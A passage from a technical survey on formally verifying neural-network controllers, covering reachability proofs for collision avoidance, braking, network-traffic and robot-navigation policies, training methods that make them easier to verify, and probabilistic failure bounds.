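4. They repeated the last two steps until no earlier states remained, or until they reached a state with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, where an encounter can begin.

If every branch runs out of earlier states, no encounter can end in a collision. The method doesn't analyse the network's weights, so the network can have any size or design, as long as the number of grid points stays manageable. The proof applies to a modified controller that rounds its inputs. If the proof fails, a finer grid brings the modified controller closer to the original.

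Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found collisions that also occur with the original, unrounded networks. They had assumed favorable conditions, with perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows each advisory instantly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Any realistic set of conditions would include these easy cases, so the system is also unsafe under harder assumptions. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would have been much weaker evidence, because it would not have covered slow pilots or turning intruders. They did prove the rounded version safe after restricting the speed of the aircraft that carries the system.

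### Braking and following

Tran and colleagues' emergency brake remains one of the clearest cases of a closed-loop proof for a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They used deep deterministic policy gradient, an algorithm that trains one network to act and another to predict the reward. The reward penalised a crash in proportion to its impact, and penalised stopping more than five metres short of the obstacle. It had no term for the property they later verified, that a full brake would still work, so the network was not trained to satisfy it.

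Two earlier kinds of bound, intervals and ordinary polyhedra, failed on the car within two steps. The second network, which converts braking force into acceleration, also takes the speed as an input. The earlier bounds don't keep the relationship between force and speed, so they include hard braking at speeds where the policy would never brake hard. Tran and colleagues used *star sets*, which resemble zonotopes but allow linear constraints on the factors. Star sets keep the relationship because they express force and speed as functions of the same factors.

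The star-set method computed the car's reachable set exactly by dividing it whenever a ReLU could be either on or off. The number of pieces grew with time, and 50 steps took 831 seconds. A faster version, which encloses all the pieces in a single box after every step, took 104 seconds and had almost no error for the first 45 steps. The box discards the relationship between distance and speed from one step to the next, but for this car it was enough to keep such relationships within each step.

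They also analysed the car-following problem that later became an ARCH-COMP benchmark, using four networks trained to replace an existing controller. They divided the lead car's starting positions into ranges two metres wide. The network with five layers of 20 neurons passed for every range from 90 to 110 metres. The largest network, with ten such layers, passed only from 100 metres up, and each range took far longer to check. Random simulations found no failures for any network when the lead car started at 70 metres or more, but found some for all four between 65 and 70. Between 70 and 100 metres, the largest network may therefore be safe or may fail in a way the simulations missed.

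The same problem gives a rough measure of how much faster the tools have become. In 2019, verifying the ten ranges for the five-layer network took about 51 minutes in total. In 2026, the three tools that hold each action constant between decisions verified the whole range in 0.5 to 3.2 seconds, on a larger computer.

### Controllers for network traffic

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool for verifying controllers that manage computer systems rather than physical plants. The paper applies it to three controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Aurora sets the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet, Pensieve picks the resolution of streamed video, and DeepRM assigns jobs to a computing cluster. Their original networks have 48, 384 and 20 neurons, respectively.

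No equations describe how the internet will respond to a change in sending rate, so whiRL uses a weaker model. Aurora's input is a record of its last ten measurements of delay and lost packets. At each step the oldest measurement drops out and a new one enters, which may take any value the scenario permits. To examine k decisions, whiRL makes k copies of the neural network, connects their inputs by this rule, and uses a verifier to search for a sequence that breaks the requirement. If none exists, the requirement holds for all traffic behavior the scenario permits, but only for runs or loops of up to k decisions.

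| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Does not keep the same rate forever in excellent conditions | No counterexample up to 10 decisions |
| Aurora | Eventually raises its rate in excellent conditions | Counterexample with 2 decisions |
| Aurora | Lowers its rate when at least half its packets are lost | Counterexample with 1 decision |
| Aurora | Eventually lowers its rate if such losses continue | No counterexample up to 8 decisions |
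| Pensieve | Eventually leaves the lowest resolution when downloads are fast | Counterexamples for every length from 2 to 8 |
| Pensieve | Eventually drops to the lowest resolution when downloads are slow | No counterexample for lengths from 2 to 8 |

Although whiRL examined only two decisions, it showed that Aurora's failure in excellent conditions can last forever, because the run returns to an earlier state and can repeat. Aurora lowers its rate to the minimum and stays there while the connection is idle. Finding no counterexample is weaker evidence, since a longer loop could still exist. Checking longer runs soon becomes impractical. For Aurora's fourth requirement, checking three decisions took seconds, eight took hours, and nine had not finished after a day.

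whiRL proved one of four requirements for DeepRM and found counterexamples to the other three, each after a single decision. In two of the counterexamples, the policy tried to start another job when the cluster was completely full.

The published systems may not have these failures. Eliyahu and colleagues' verifier could not handle Aurora's smooth activation functions, so they replaced them with ReLUs and retrained the network. They also made Pensieve and DeepRM always take their top-scoring action, whereas the originals pick actions at random according to their probabilities. Some of the systems also have hand-written rules that override the network when its decision looks unreasonable.

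The checks were perhaps more useful for diagnosing training. Eliyahu and colleagues repeated them throughout the training of Aurora. The two requirements that the finished network met already held after the first of seven training episodes, and the two that it failed never held. They suspect that the reward function caused the failures. Pensieve's reward function, for instance, heavily penalizes letting the video stall, which may explain why Pensieve learned to be careful on slow connections but not to use fast ones. If so, longer training with the same reward would not have helped.

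### Planners too large to verify

All the networks so far are small enough to analyse directly. Robots increasingly get their routes from generative models with millions of parameters, which no reachability tool can bound usefully. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) instead verifies a small network, the tracking controller that steers the robot along the route the large model proposes. Once the route is fixed, it is only a list of numbers, so the closed loop contains just the tracking controller and the plant.

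That controller has two hidden layers of 8 or 16 neurons. It learned from the gradient of its tracking error through the plant equations, so this is not a case of reinforcement learning. Nath and colleagues bound all 100 steps in one symbolic calculation with CROWN:

| Plant | State variables | Time to compute the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane | 6 | 123 s |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions | 12 | 2,153 s |

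If the bound for a route touches an obstacle or misses the goal, they discard the route and ask the planner for another. They store the accepted routes in a library. When the robot runs, the planner proposes a route, and the robot follows the most similar one in the library. They prove that, with enough stored routes and no disturbances, the robot will probably take a path close to the one it would have taken by following the planner's route, as long as that route was safe to track.

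In one test, a planner based on a diffusion model, the technique behind many image generators, produced 126 routes for the planar quadcopter. Executing the routes directly was safe for 78.5% of them. Tracking them with the small controller raised this to 94.4%, and using only verified routes raised it to 100% for the chosen set of starting states. For routes drawn by a general-purpose vision-language model for a wheeled vehicle, tracking without verification was safe in only 16% of 50 trials. The guarantee comes mostly from rejecting routes that fail verification. The planner remains unverified, and if it never proposes a route that passes, the robot has no route known to be safe.

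Nath and colleagues also give an example of what random testing can miss. A million simulations of one quadcopter route produced only seven collisions, while the computed bound overlapped the obstacle straight away. It took the seven runs to prove that a collision was possible, because the bound could have included states the quadcopter cannot reach. But the overlap was a good reason to reject the route, and finding it took much less computation than a million simulations.

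### Bounds on a navigating robot's actions

Many papers that report "reachability verification" prove something narrower than the safety of the closed loop. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), He, Huang and colleagues trained a wheeled robot to cross an arena ten metres wide with eight obstacles. The policy's inputs are a laser scan reduced to 20 distances, the goal's position and the policy's last action. Training limited the average number of dangerous steps in the worst 10% of runs, rather than across all runs.

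After training, they assumed, for each state the robot had visited, that every input could be wrong by up to 0.01. POLAR, a tool based on Taylor models, then computed guaranteed bounds on the speed and turning rate the network could choose. They picked nine combinations of speed and turning rate from those bounds, simulated each for one control interval, and counted the state as safe if none led to a collision. The *safety rate* is the share of visited states counted as safe.

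He and colleagues prove only the bounds on the actions. They make clear that the rest is a sampled test, not a proof that the robot stays safe. The test covers only one decision ahead, and only from states the robot visited. It is a step-wise check, in the sense defined at the start, with a little physics added.

The check still ranked the methods differently from the usual score, which is the average number of steps a robot spends too close to an obstacle. Of the methods that limited risk during training, one called RCPO had the lowest average, at 1.17 compared with 1.52 for the new method, so it would normally rank as the safest. But its safety rate was lower than the new method's (97.4% compared with 99.1%), and it collided in more runs (4% compared with 1.7%). RCPO spent less time near obstacles, but small errors in its readings were more likely to push it into one. The differences are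 small, and the collision rates varied by about five percentage points between training runs, so this evidence is suggestive rather than firm.

### When the machine differs from the model

A proof holds for the model of the machine, but even a modest difference between the model's behavior and the real machine's can remove the guarantee for the real machine.

In the running example, the policy applies −0.5x, limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, and [−1, 1] is an invariant. If each action takes effect three steps late, the network and every calculation in the proof stay the same, but the state can leave [−1, 1]. Starting at 1 with no earlier actions pending, the state stays at 1 for three steps and then falls by 0.5 per step. The delayed actions keep pushing it down after it has passed zero. It reaches −1 after seven steps, leaves the interval on the eighth, and from then on swings between −1.25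 and 1.25 forever.

The analyst can account for the difference by including it in the model. For a known delay, the state can include the actions that have not yet taken effect, which turns this one-variable system into a four-variable one. For errors in the equations or the sensors, the analyst can add disturbances with stated limits, as earlier sections described. Both changes make a proof harder to find, and the result still depends on the real delays and errors staying within the limits, which only measurement can support.

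The cases in this section differ widely in how closely they connect the equations to a real system. The competition verdicts apply only to the equations. Tran and colleagues compared their two-variable car model with the CARLA simulator from the same starting state and found that the paths matched closely, but CARLA is itself a model, and they did not test a real car. If real brakes took an extra tenth of a second to respond, the car would travel about 2.5 metres further before slowing, more than the 1.88 metres it had to spare in the simulator. The policy might make up for some of the extra distance by braking harder later.

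Nath and colleagues sometimes replaced the equations for the vehicle's motion with a network trained on two million examples of that motion. This lets people use the method when they don't have good equations, but the proof is then about the learned model. It applies to the vehicle only if the disturbance limits are wide enough to include the model's errors.

Eliyahu and colleagues' approach is less exposed to this problem. They let the network traffic respond in any way that fits the scenario, so they don't rely on a detailed model of the internet that could be wrong. This works because they asked about simple patterns of behaviour. The same approach would give no useful bound for a car, because it would let the car respond to its brakes in any way at all.

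Only two of the cases involved a physical machine. Nath and colleagues ran a wheeled robot on two tasks, using routes that a vision-language model had drawn from a photograph and a written instruction. The robot stayed inside the computed set both times. This is the only direct comparison here between a closed-loop bound and a machine. If the robot had left the set, that would have shown that the model of the robot or its disturbance limits were wrong. The result is encouraging, but we would also expect it from a loose bound, even if the model were somewhat inaccurate.

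He and colleagues ran a much larger test of their weaker check, with 500 trials on a Clearpath Jackal robot in a laboratory laid out like the simulation. The success rate fell from 98.3% in simulation to 90.0% on the robot, which they attribute to harder physical conditions, including sensor noise and motor delays. Collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0% of runs. The safety rate barely changed, from 99.1% to 99.2%.

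The paper takes the steady safety rate as a sign that the policy keeps its margins in the real world, but it could equally mean that the check misses whatever caused the extra collisions. The check allows for small reading errors but not for late actions, and it simulates each action with the same idealised motion that the real robot departed from. In the real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of the states still passed, which is not surprising because many of them were probably far from any obstacle. But the safety rate stayed level while collisions rose almost fivefold, so it cannot be used to detect when the robot has departed from its model.

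## Training experiments that make controllers easier to verify

The verification tools described so far analyse a network after training. Researchers can also change the training to make the network easier to bound. The navigation benchmark in the 2026 competition directly measures how much this helps, because it includes two networks of the same size that learned the same task in different ways.

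A robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and has to be in a square around the origin six seconds later. A square obstacle, from 1 to 2 on both axes, stands directly in the way. The state consists of two position coordinates, a heading and a speed, and the network chooses a turning rate and an acceleration every 0.2 seconds. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced the "standard" controller, while the "robust" one trained on sets of states. Sasaki and colleagues report these times:

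| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 s | 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 s, 640 pieces | 22 s, 25 pieces |
| JuliaReach | Not verified | 7.6 s |
| immrax | No result reported | 33 s, 225 pieces |

CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that both controllers avoid the obstacle and reach the goal from every declared starting state, but one tool took 180 times as long to prove it for one controller as for the other.

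### Penalising the size of the action set

The robust controller comes from set-based reinforcement learning, a method that Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) describe in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It extends deep deterministic policy gradient, the algorithm that trained the braking car, whose acting network is called the actor and whose reward-predicting network is called the critic. Training on sets works as follows:

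1. Surround the observed state with a box that extends a distance ε in each direction. The box contains every reading that a sensor with errors up to ε could give.
2. Pass the box through the actor as a zonotope. The result contains every action the policy could take on those readings.
3. Apply the action at the centre of that set, plus some random noise for exploration, and record the reward and the next state.
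4. Update the actor with a gradient for the whole set. The centre moves towards actions that the critic rates more highly, and the other actions in the set move towards the centre.

The pull towards the centre comes from a penalty on the logarithm of the set's width. With a logarithm, narrowing the set by a tenth brings the same benefit whether the set is wide or narrow. In one version of the method the critic also trains on sets, and its loss shows the two aims side by side:

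loss = ½(c − y)² + (η/ε) · ln(width)

Here c is the centre of the critic's output set, y is the reward the critic should have predicted, and η controls how much a narrow output set matters compared with an accurate prediction.

The running example shows what the penalty can do. Suppose the reading is 0 and ε is 0.1. The policy's actions then range from −0.05 to 0.05, a width of 0.1, but the zonotope is 0.15 wide because either neuron could be on or off. Training could bring the computed width down to 0.1 by weakening the policy to u = −x/3 with the same two neurons. The policy would then react less to sensor errors, but each step would remove only a third of the state instead of half. Training could also leave the policy's actions alone and replace the two neurons with one:

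u = 0.5 − 0.5·ReLU(x + 1)

This gives the same action as before for every x in [−1, 1]. The neuron is always on over that range, so the analysis adds no slack. The penalty falls by the same amount in both cases, although only the weaker policy behaves differently.

Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a quadrotor that moves up and down, an inverted pendulum and the navigation robot. They compared it with ordinary training and with adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm looks for individual bad readings and the policy trains on those. For each policy, they used CORA to prove a lower bound on the total reward against a *sensor adversary*, an imagined opponent who picks the worst reading within the limit at every step. They could verify the set-trained policies under errors up to nine times larger than for the other policies. One quadrotor policy trained with errors of up to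 0.1 was provably stable with errors of up to 0.15.

Training with sets can also help verifiers that use a different kind of set. CROWN-Reach, which does not use zonotopes, verified the set-trained navigation controller much faster than the standard one. NNV verified the set-trained controller in 32 minutes but did not verify the standard one. Training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as usual when only the actor used sets, and 4.2 to 5.3 times as long when the critic used them too.

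### Training on a bound over several steps

Set-based training narrows the range of actions at each decision, but verification depends on the states the closed loop reaches after many decisions. Many reachability bounds are differentiable, so a training algorithm can compute how each weight affects a bound over several steps and adjust the weights to improve it.

Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning through Model-Based Abstract Interpretation*, train controllers using a lower bound on reward. Their method, CAROL, does not need the plant equations because it learns a model of the plant from experience. It runs the policy in that model with intervals in place of numbers. At each step it widens the observation by the permitted sensor error, bounds the action, the next state and the reward, and adds an allowance for the model's error. It adds up the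 lowest rewards to get a worst-case total. Training maximises the ordinary reward while keeping the gap between the ordinary and worst-case totals below a chosen limit.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a state that starts at 1. The policy's action equals its reading of the state, and the next state and the reward both equal the state plus the action. With exact readings, the total reward over two steps is 6. If each reading can be wrong by up to 0.5, the total is between 4 and 8, so the certified lower bound is 4.

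Because the model comes from data, the guarantee is probabilistic. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true worst-case reward R satisfies

R ≥ R̂ − √(Var/(δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T) · C

where R̂ is the average bound over N simulated runs, Var is the variance of those bounds, T is the number of steps, C is a constant, and δ_E is the chance that the model's error exceeds its allowance. More runs shrink the middle term but not the last one. In the experiments δ_E was 0.1, which makes the last term 0.65C after 10 steps and 0.88C after 20.

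The test systems were Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant, four simulated bodies that learn to hop, walk or run. They come from MuJoCo, a physics simulator whose dynamics the closed-loop tools do not yet support. The policies trained with sensor errors of up to 0.05 or 0.075, but the certificates covered errors of only 1/255, 13 to 19 times smaller. Even for errors this small, the bound had become poor by 10 steps for Ant and by 20 for HalfCheetah. It was still consistently better than the bounds for policies trained with SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which limit the effect of sensor errors on one decision at a time.

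Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, train for safety at every step up to a horizon K. A bound over 50 steps of an untrained policy would be too loose to give useful guidance, so they lengthen the horizon gradually:

1. Start from a policy trained by an existing method for safe reinforcement learning, and cut the initial set into a grid.
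2. Bound the states after one step with α,β-CROWN. If a bound overlaps the unsafe set, continue training with a penalty on the overlap.
3. When one step is safe, or after a fixed number of attempts, move on to two steps, then three, and so on up to K.
4. Store the starting regions that came close to the unsafe set at each step and keep training on them, so that a correction at step 30 does not undo the safety of step 10.

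For a forbidden interval [a, b] and a bound [l, u], the penalty is max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0). If the forbidden interval is [2, 3] and the bound is [1.5, 2.2], the penalty is 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.3, and it falls to zero once the upper end of the bound drops to 2. As with the width penalty, training can lower this penalty by moving the real states or by tightening the bound around them.

Training through 50 copies of the policy and the plant would take too much memory, so Wu and colleagues restart the bound from a box computed several steps earlier and train only through the steps after it. For lane following with a 20-step horizon, this cut the time for 20 rounds of training on one region from 186 seconds to 25.

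Some starting regions still fail. Wu and colleagues group them by the kind of violation and train a modified copy of the policy for each group. When the system runs, its starting state determines which copy takes control. A single policy was enough for lane following. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, one policy could be proved safe for only 74.7% of the starting regions, and the additional copies covered the rest.

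| System | State variables | Steps proved safe | Most steps proved for any of six other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 |

These horizons are short in real time. A quadrotor step lasts 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second of a ten-second flight and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. Wu and colleagues also simulated complete runs from ten million starting states per system and found no violations, but this doesn't prove that none exist. Each proof represents the plant with a small neural network fitted to the equations of motion and doesn't account for the error of the fit.

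### Simpler policies and local repairs

Another approach is to restrict the form of the policy before training begins. Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, divide the state space into boxes and give each box its own linear rule. With two state variables, the rule in each box has the form

u = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂

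A neural network takes the edges of the box as input and outputs b, c₁ and c₂, so standard training algorithms still work. After training, Tian and colleagues run this network once per box and write down the rules. They then analyse the rules and the plant with Flow*, without having to approximate a network. The running example would need only one box, with the rule u = −0.5x.

This removes the effect of network size on verification time. On a system with three state variables, verification took about 3.3 seconds whether the network behind the rules had three layers of 100 neurons or four layers of 200. For a conventional policy with four layers of 200, POLAR took 157 seconds and Verisig 2.0 took 1,443 on one processor core. Across 26 combinations of task and network, Tian and colleagues verified all their policies, while POLAR verified 20 of the conventional ones.

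A policy for balancing a pole on a cart needed 16 boxes and took 151 seconds to verify. Bounding 15 steps for a quadrotor with 12 state variables took about 18 minutes, whereas POLAR completed only two steps of the conventional version in two hours. However, the quadrotor only had to climb above a given height, and one linear rule for the whole state space was enough to reach the required reward. The result is therefore weak evidence about 12-variable tasks that need a neural network.

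In the controllers that Kresse and colleagues studied, each box, or *cell*, has a single fixed action. These controllers are digital circuits that round their inputs, and all states that round to the same values share a cell. An engineer can change the action in one cell without affecting any other, which is impossible with an ordinary network, where retraining to fix one fault can introduce another. Kresse and colleagues use this property in ReachECO, a method for repairing a controller that has failed verification:

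1. Follow the reachable states forward until the action in some cell could lead to the unsafe set.
2. Look for another action in that cell that keeps every possible next state safe.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for an action that leaves a safe way to continue, and keep going back as far as necessary.
4. Choose one action per cell so that all the corrections found so far work together, staying close to the original policy.
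5. Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes affect.

The search either ends with a proof or returns "unknown". In cruise control, with the car in front at constant speed, the search repaired five controllers and proved each one safe for unlimited time. This took 19 seconds on average and changed 12.6% of the cells. When Kresse and colleagues supplied the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable, the search took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. With the same information, retraining on the verifier's counterexamples also led to a proof, but changed 97% of the cells. Further training without a verifier produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

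They also trained three circuit controllers for the competition's spacecraft docking plant and proved that each one docks while obeying the speed limit. The competition's own docking network still has no proof. The three proofs start from a larger initial set that contains the competition's. Each proof covered more than 850 steps and took 15 to 65 minutes. One controller needed no repair, one needed changes in five cells, and the third needed changes in 3,309, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

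### What the guarantees cost in performance

The table gives rewards measured without sensor errors or attacks. It compares CAROL with the algorithm it builds on, the curriculum with the highest-scoring of the six other methods, and the repaired controllers with their earlier versions.

| Method | Task | Reward | Comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAROL | Hopper | 3,290 | 3,246 | +1% |
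| CAROL | Walker2d | 3,784 | 3,816 | −1% |
| CAROL | HalfCheetah | 5,822 | 7,706 | −24% |
| CAROL | Ant | 5,697 | 4,052 | +41% |
| Curriculum | Lane following | 214 | 383 | −44% |
| Curriculum | Car among moving obstacles | 401 | 393 | +2% |
| Curriculum | Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 401 | 411 | −2% |
| Curriculum | Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 364 | 374 | −3% |
| Curriculum | Quadrotor in three dimensions | 122 | 145 | −16% |
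| Repair | Cruise control, average of five | 3,861 | 2,434 | +59% |
| Repair | Docking, third controller | 3.06 | 3.00 | +2% |

The verified policy's clearest loss of reward is in lane following. Each step there earns e^(−d), where d is the distance from an ideal state in which the car is in the middle of the lane, pointing straight ahead and moving at the target speed. Averaged over 500 steps, the verified policy earns 0.43 per step and the best alternative earns 0.77, so the verified policy stays much further from the ideal. The losses on HalfCheetah and the three-dimensional quadrotor are less certain because rewards there varied a lot. The highest-scoring alternative on that quadrotor also broke the safety rules from about 12% of starting states.

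Wendl and colleagues found that the quadrotor climbed to its target height more slowly when only the actor trained on sets. With little or no sensor error, such policies could do worse than ordinary ones. Dividing the penalty between the actor's output and the critic's could recover some of the lost performance. The competition requires only that the navigation robot reach its goal on time, so it does not measure this loss of speed.

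Tian and colleagues found that linear rules and conventional networks earned similar rewards. Training the linear rules took 6% to 30% longer on the four tasks for which they list times. Kresse and colleagues found that repair raised the reward or left it unchanged, but they had already restricted the type of controller. Before repair, their docking controllers scored between 2.99 and 3.07, compared with 3.10 for the competition's network. That difference is small given how much scores varied between runs.

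### Safer behaviour or easier analysis

A tighter bound may mean that the policy stays further from danger, or only that the tool has less trouble with the network. Telling these apart takes evidence that does not come from the bound, such as simulated runs or attacks. Wu and colleagues provide both kinds of evidence for the same policies. PPO-Lag, one of the six methods they compared with theirs, penalises safety violations during training but does not use a verifier:

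| System and horizon | Training method | Starting regions proved safe | Sampled starting states that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles, 50 steps | PPO-Lag | 0% | 99.7% |
| Same | Curriculum | 100% | 100% |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions, 15 steps | PPO-Lag | 0% | 85.2% |
| Same | Curriculum | 100% | 100% |

In two dimensions, nearly all of the improvement is in what the verifier can prove, since the PPO-Lag policy was already safe from 99.7% of the sampled states. In three dimensions, the curriculum also removed failures from about 15% of starting states. The two percentage columns are not quite comparable, because a single unsafe state prevents the verifier from proving a whole region safe.

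CAROL's results are also mixed. When an attack algorithm chose the sensor errors, the base algorithm's reward on Ant fell from 4,052 to 406, while CAROL's fell only from 5,697 to 5,362, so the two controllers behaved very differently under attack. But SA-PPO kept 5,327 under the same attack and was level with CAROL on Hopper, even though its certified bounds were worse on both tasks. The difference between CAROL's and SA-PPO's bounds therefore seems to reflect how easy the controllers are to analyse more than how they behave. This is not conclusive, because the attack might have missed SA-PPO's worst case.

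On the navigation task, Wendl and colleagues showed simulated runs in which small sensor errors send a standard controller into the obstacle, and proved that a set-trained controller avoids it despite such errors. The two controllers therefore differ in safety on this task. In the competition version, which has no sensor errors, both are safe and differ only in how hard they are to verify. Sensitivity probably explains both differences, because a policy that reacts strongly to small changes in its input is easily misled by a bad reading and also enlarges the sets that a verification tool has to track.

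Adversarially trained policies did better than ordinary ones under the attacks they had trained on, but their proved bounds were no better. Wendl and colleagues conclude that the policies were robust only to those attacks, although the bounds may also have been too loose to show an improvement. They also trained set-based policies for Hopper that held up well under random noise and under attack. No tool could verify these policies, so this result is evidence only about their behaviour in tests.

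The tighter bounds for linear rules seem to come almost entirely from easier analysis. When Tian and colleagues added increasing noise to the observations, the rewards of both kinds of policy fell at a similar rate. The policies did not always take the same route to the goal, which could have made some easier to bound. To check this, the researchers trained three more networks of each kind for the pole and the quadrotor, and again got much tighter bounds for the linear rules.

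Kresse and colleagues report one repair that clearly fixed real failures and one that may not have. Before repair, the third docking controller was unsafe in about 24% of test runs from the initial set. A controller for a car that steers between two obstacles had no unsafe runs in 1,000, but the bound on its reachable states touched the unsafe set at the third step. Changing 39 cells took 42 seconds and was enough to prove it safe. The sampled runs almost never visited some of those cells, and they do not settle whether the repair removed rare failures or only made the bound tighter.

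## Estimates of how likely an unsafe state is

Most of the proofs so far require that no state in a set can lead to failure. Such a proof fails if the set contains even one bad state, however rarely the system would be in it. An engineer may instead want to show that the probability of failure is at most p.

A probability estimate can distinguish between two starting states that a worst-case analysis treats alike because failure is possible from both. In the running example, each step adds the policy's action, −0.5x limited to between −0.5 and 0.5, and then a disturbance. The unsafe set is x ≥ 2. Suppose the disturbance is 0.7 on one step in 32, at random, and zero otherwise. From x = 0.6, the state reaches 2 within six steps only if all six disturbances are 0.7, which has a probability of (1/32)⁶, or about one in a billion. From x = 1.8, a disturbance of 0.7 on the first step is enough,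 so the probability is about 3%.

A proved bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state depends on a model that specifies how often disturbances occur. The bound is certain as long as the model is right, including its probabilities. Supermartingale certificates, described earlier, are one way to obtain such a bound. A statistical estimate comes from observed runs and needs no equations for the system. The sample may be unrepresentative by chance, so the estimate has a confidence level as well as a failure rate.

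### Proving a bound on the probability

In 2020, Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proved bounds for controllers whose hardware sometimes misbehaves. In their tests, the actuator carries out each action twice with probability 0.2. The plant equations are known and otherwise involve no chance. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the initial set into boxes.
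2. Split each box until the policy takes a single action throughout each piece, using bounds on the network's outputs to check.
3. For each piece, use interval arithmetic to find the box the system reaches if the action happens once, and the box it reaches if the action happens twice. Give these boxes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.
4. Repeat from the new boxes until the horizon. A box that contains any unsafe state counts as a failure.
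5. Work back from the last step to find the highest probability of failure, always assuming that the state is in the worst piece of its box.

The first four steps produce a *Markov decision process*, a model in which each step is a choice followed by a random outcome. Here the choice is which piece of the box contains the state. The fifth step is a standard calculation in *probabilistic model checking*, and existing software performs it.

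For example, suppose the plant is x' = x + u and the policy sets u to −0.5 when x is zero or more and to 0.5 otherwise. Every state at or below −0.9 is unsafe. From the box [0, 0.4], one step leads to [−0.5, −0.1] with probability 0.8 and to [−1, −0.6] with probability 0.2. The second box contains unsafe states, so the bound for the whole starting box is 0.2. But only starts between 0 and 0.1 can lead to an unsafe state. Splitting the box just above 0.1 lowers the bound for the upper piece to zero. Bacci and Parker refine their results by splitting the starting boxes with the highest bounds.

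The experiments covered a pendulum with two state variables and a cart and pole with four. Each policy had three layers of 64 neurons, and the horizon was seven steps. The pendulum needed about 160,000 boxes, rising to 225,000 after 50 rounds of refinement, and took about 50 minutes. Refinement lowered the bounds in many regions and found more regions where failure was impossible. The cart and pole needed up to 75,000 boxes and took about 30 minutes, and large parts of its initial set had bounds close to zero.

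Seven steps is very short for policies trained on episodes of up to 1,000 steps. The method also gives only upper bounds, which may be loose.

*Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) removes both limits for a different kind of problem, planning tasks with whole-number state variables, such as stacking blocks. The method groups states that satisfy exactly the same *predicates*, which are yes-or-no conditions such as x + y ≤ 1. It links one group to another only if the policy would take an action that leads from some state in the first to some state in the second. The number of groups is finite, so the method can bound the probability of failure over unlimited time.

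The analysis starts with one predicate, which separates unsafe states from the rest, and adds others as needed. To test a limit of 20%, the tool looks for routes to failure whose probabilities add up to more than 20%. The policy might never follow one of these routes, or two routes with a probability of 15% each might need different starting states, in which case no single start has a 30% chance of failure. The tool then adds predicates to distinguish these cases. If all the routes are possible from one start, their total is a proved lower bound on the probability of failure from that start.

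Vinzent and colleagues tested the tool on 32 combinations of task and policy. The policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of up to 64 neurons each. Within 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory, the tool determined the failure probability to within five percentage points in 16 cases. For one policy that stacks four blocks, it proved in about two hours that the probability is between 17% and 19%. Five general-purpose model checkers, which are not designed for neural networks, completed one of the 32 cases between them.

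In ten of the 16 completed cases, the policy fails at least 95% of the time from its worst starting state. The lowest upper bound on the failure probability in any case is 19%. The tests therefore show that the method can measure large failure probabilities, but they have not yet shown that it can certify small ones.

### What a number of clean runs shows

If a controller has a true failure rate of p per run, the chance that it completes N independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/N, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after N runs without a failure is therefore about 3/N. A thousand such runs give a limit of about 0.3%, and a limit of one in a billion requires about three billion runs.

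The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, at least 95% of such tests would have produced a failure. One failure in N runs raises the limit to about 4.7/N. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) gives the formula for any number of failures, under the name "holdout method".

Wu and colleagues simulated ten million starting states for each system without a violation. If they drew those states independently, the failure rate for starting states drawn the same way is below about three in ten million. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the network, the number of state variables or the length of a run.

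The rule assumes that the test runs come from the same distribution as the runs in actual use. A thousand runs on one dry afternoon are not independent samples of a year's driving. If the runs come from a simulator, the limit applies only to the simulator. He and colleagues' robot collided much more often in the laboratory than in simulation. The policy must also stay fixed. An engineer who retrains it after a failure needs new test runs, because a policy adjusted to pass the old ones may do worse elsewhere.

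A low failure rate per run can still mean frequent failures. After a thousand clean runs, the true rate could be 0.3%, and at that rate a fleet that makes a thousand runs a day would have about three failures daily. Marzari and colleagues list rare events over long horizons among the open problems in their survey. Worst-case methods can exaggerate such events, and estimating their probability at scale remains difficult.

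### Weighting proofs by how often each situation occurs

Proofs about small regions can contribute to an estimate for the whole system. The *operational profile* describes how often each situation occurs in use. Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, divide the starting states into regions and compute

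probability of failure = Σ G(i) · (1 − P(i))

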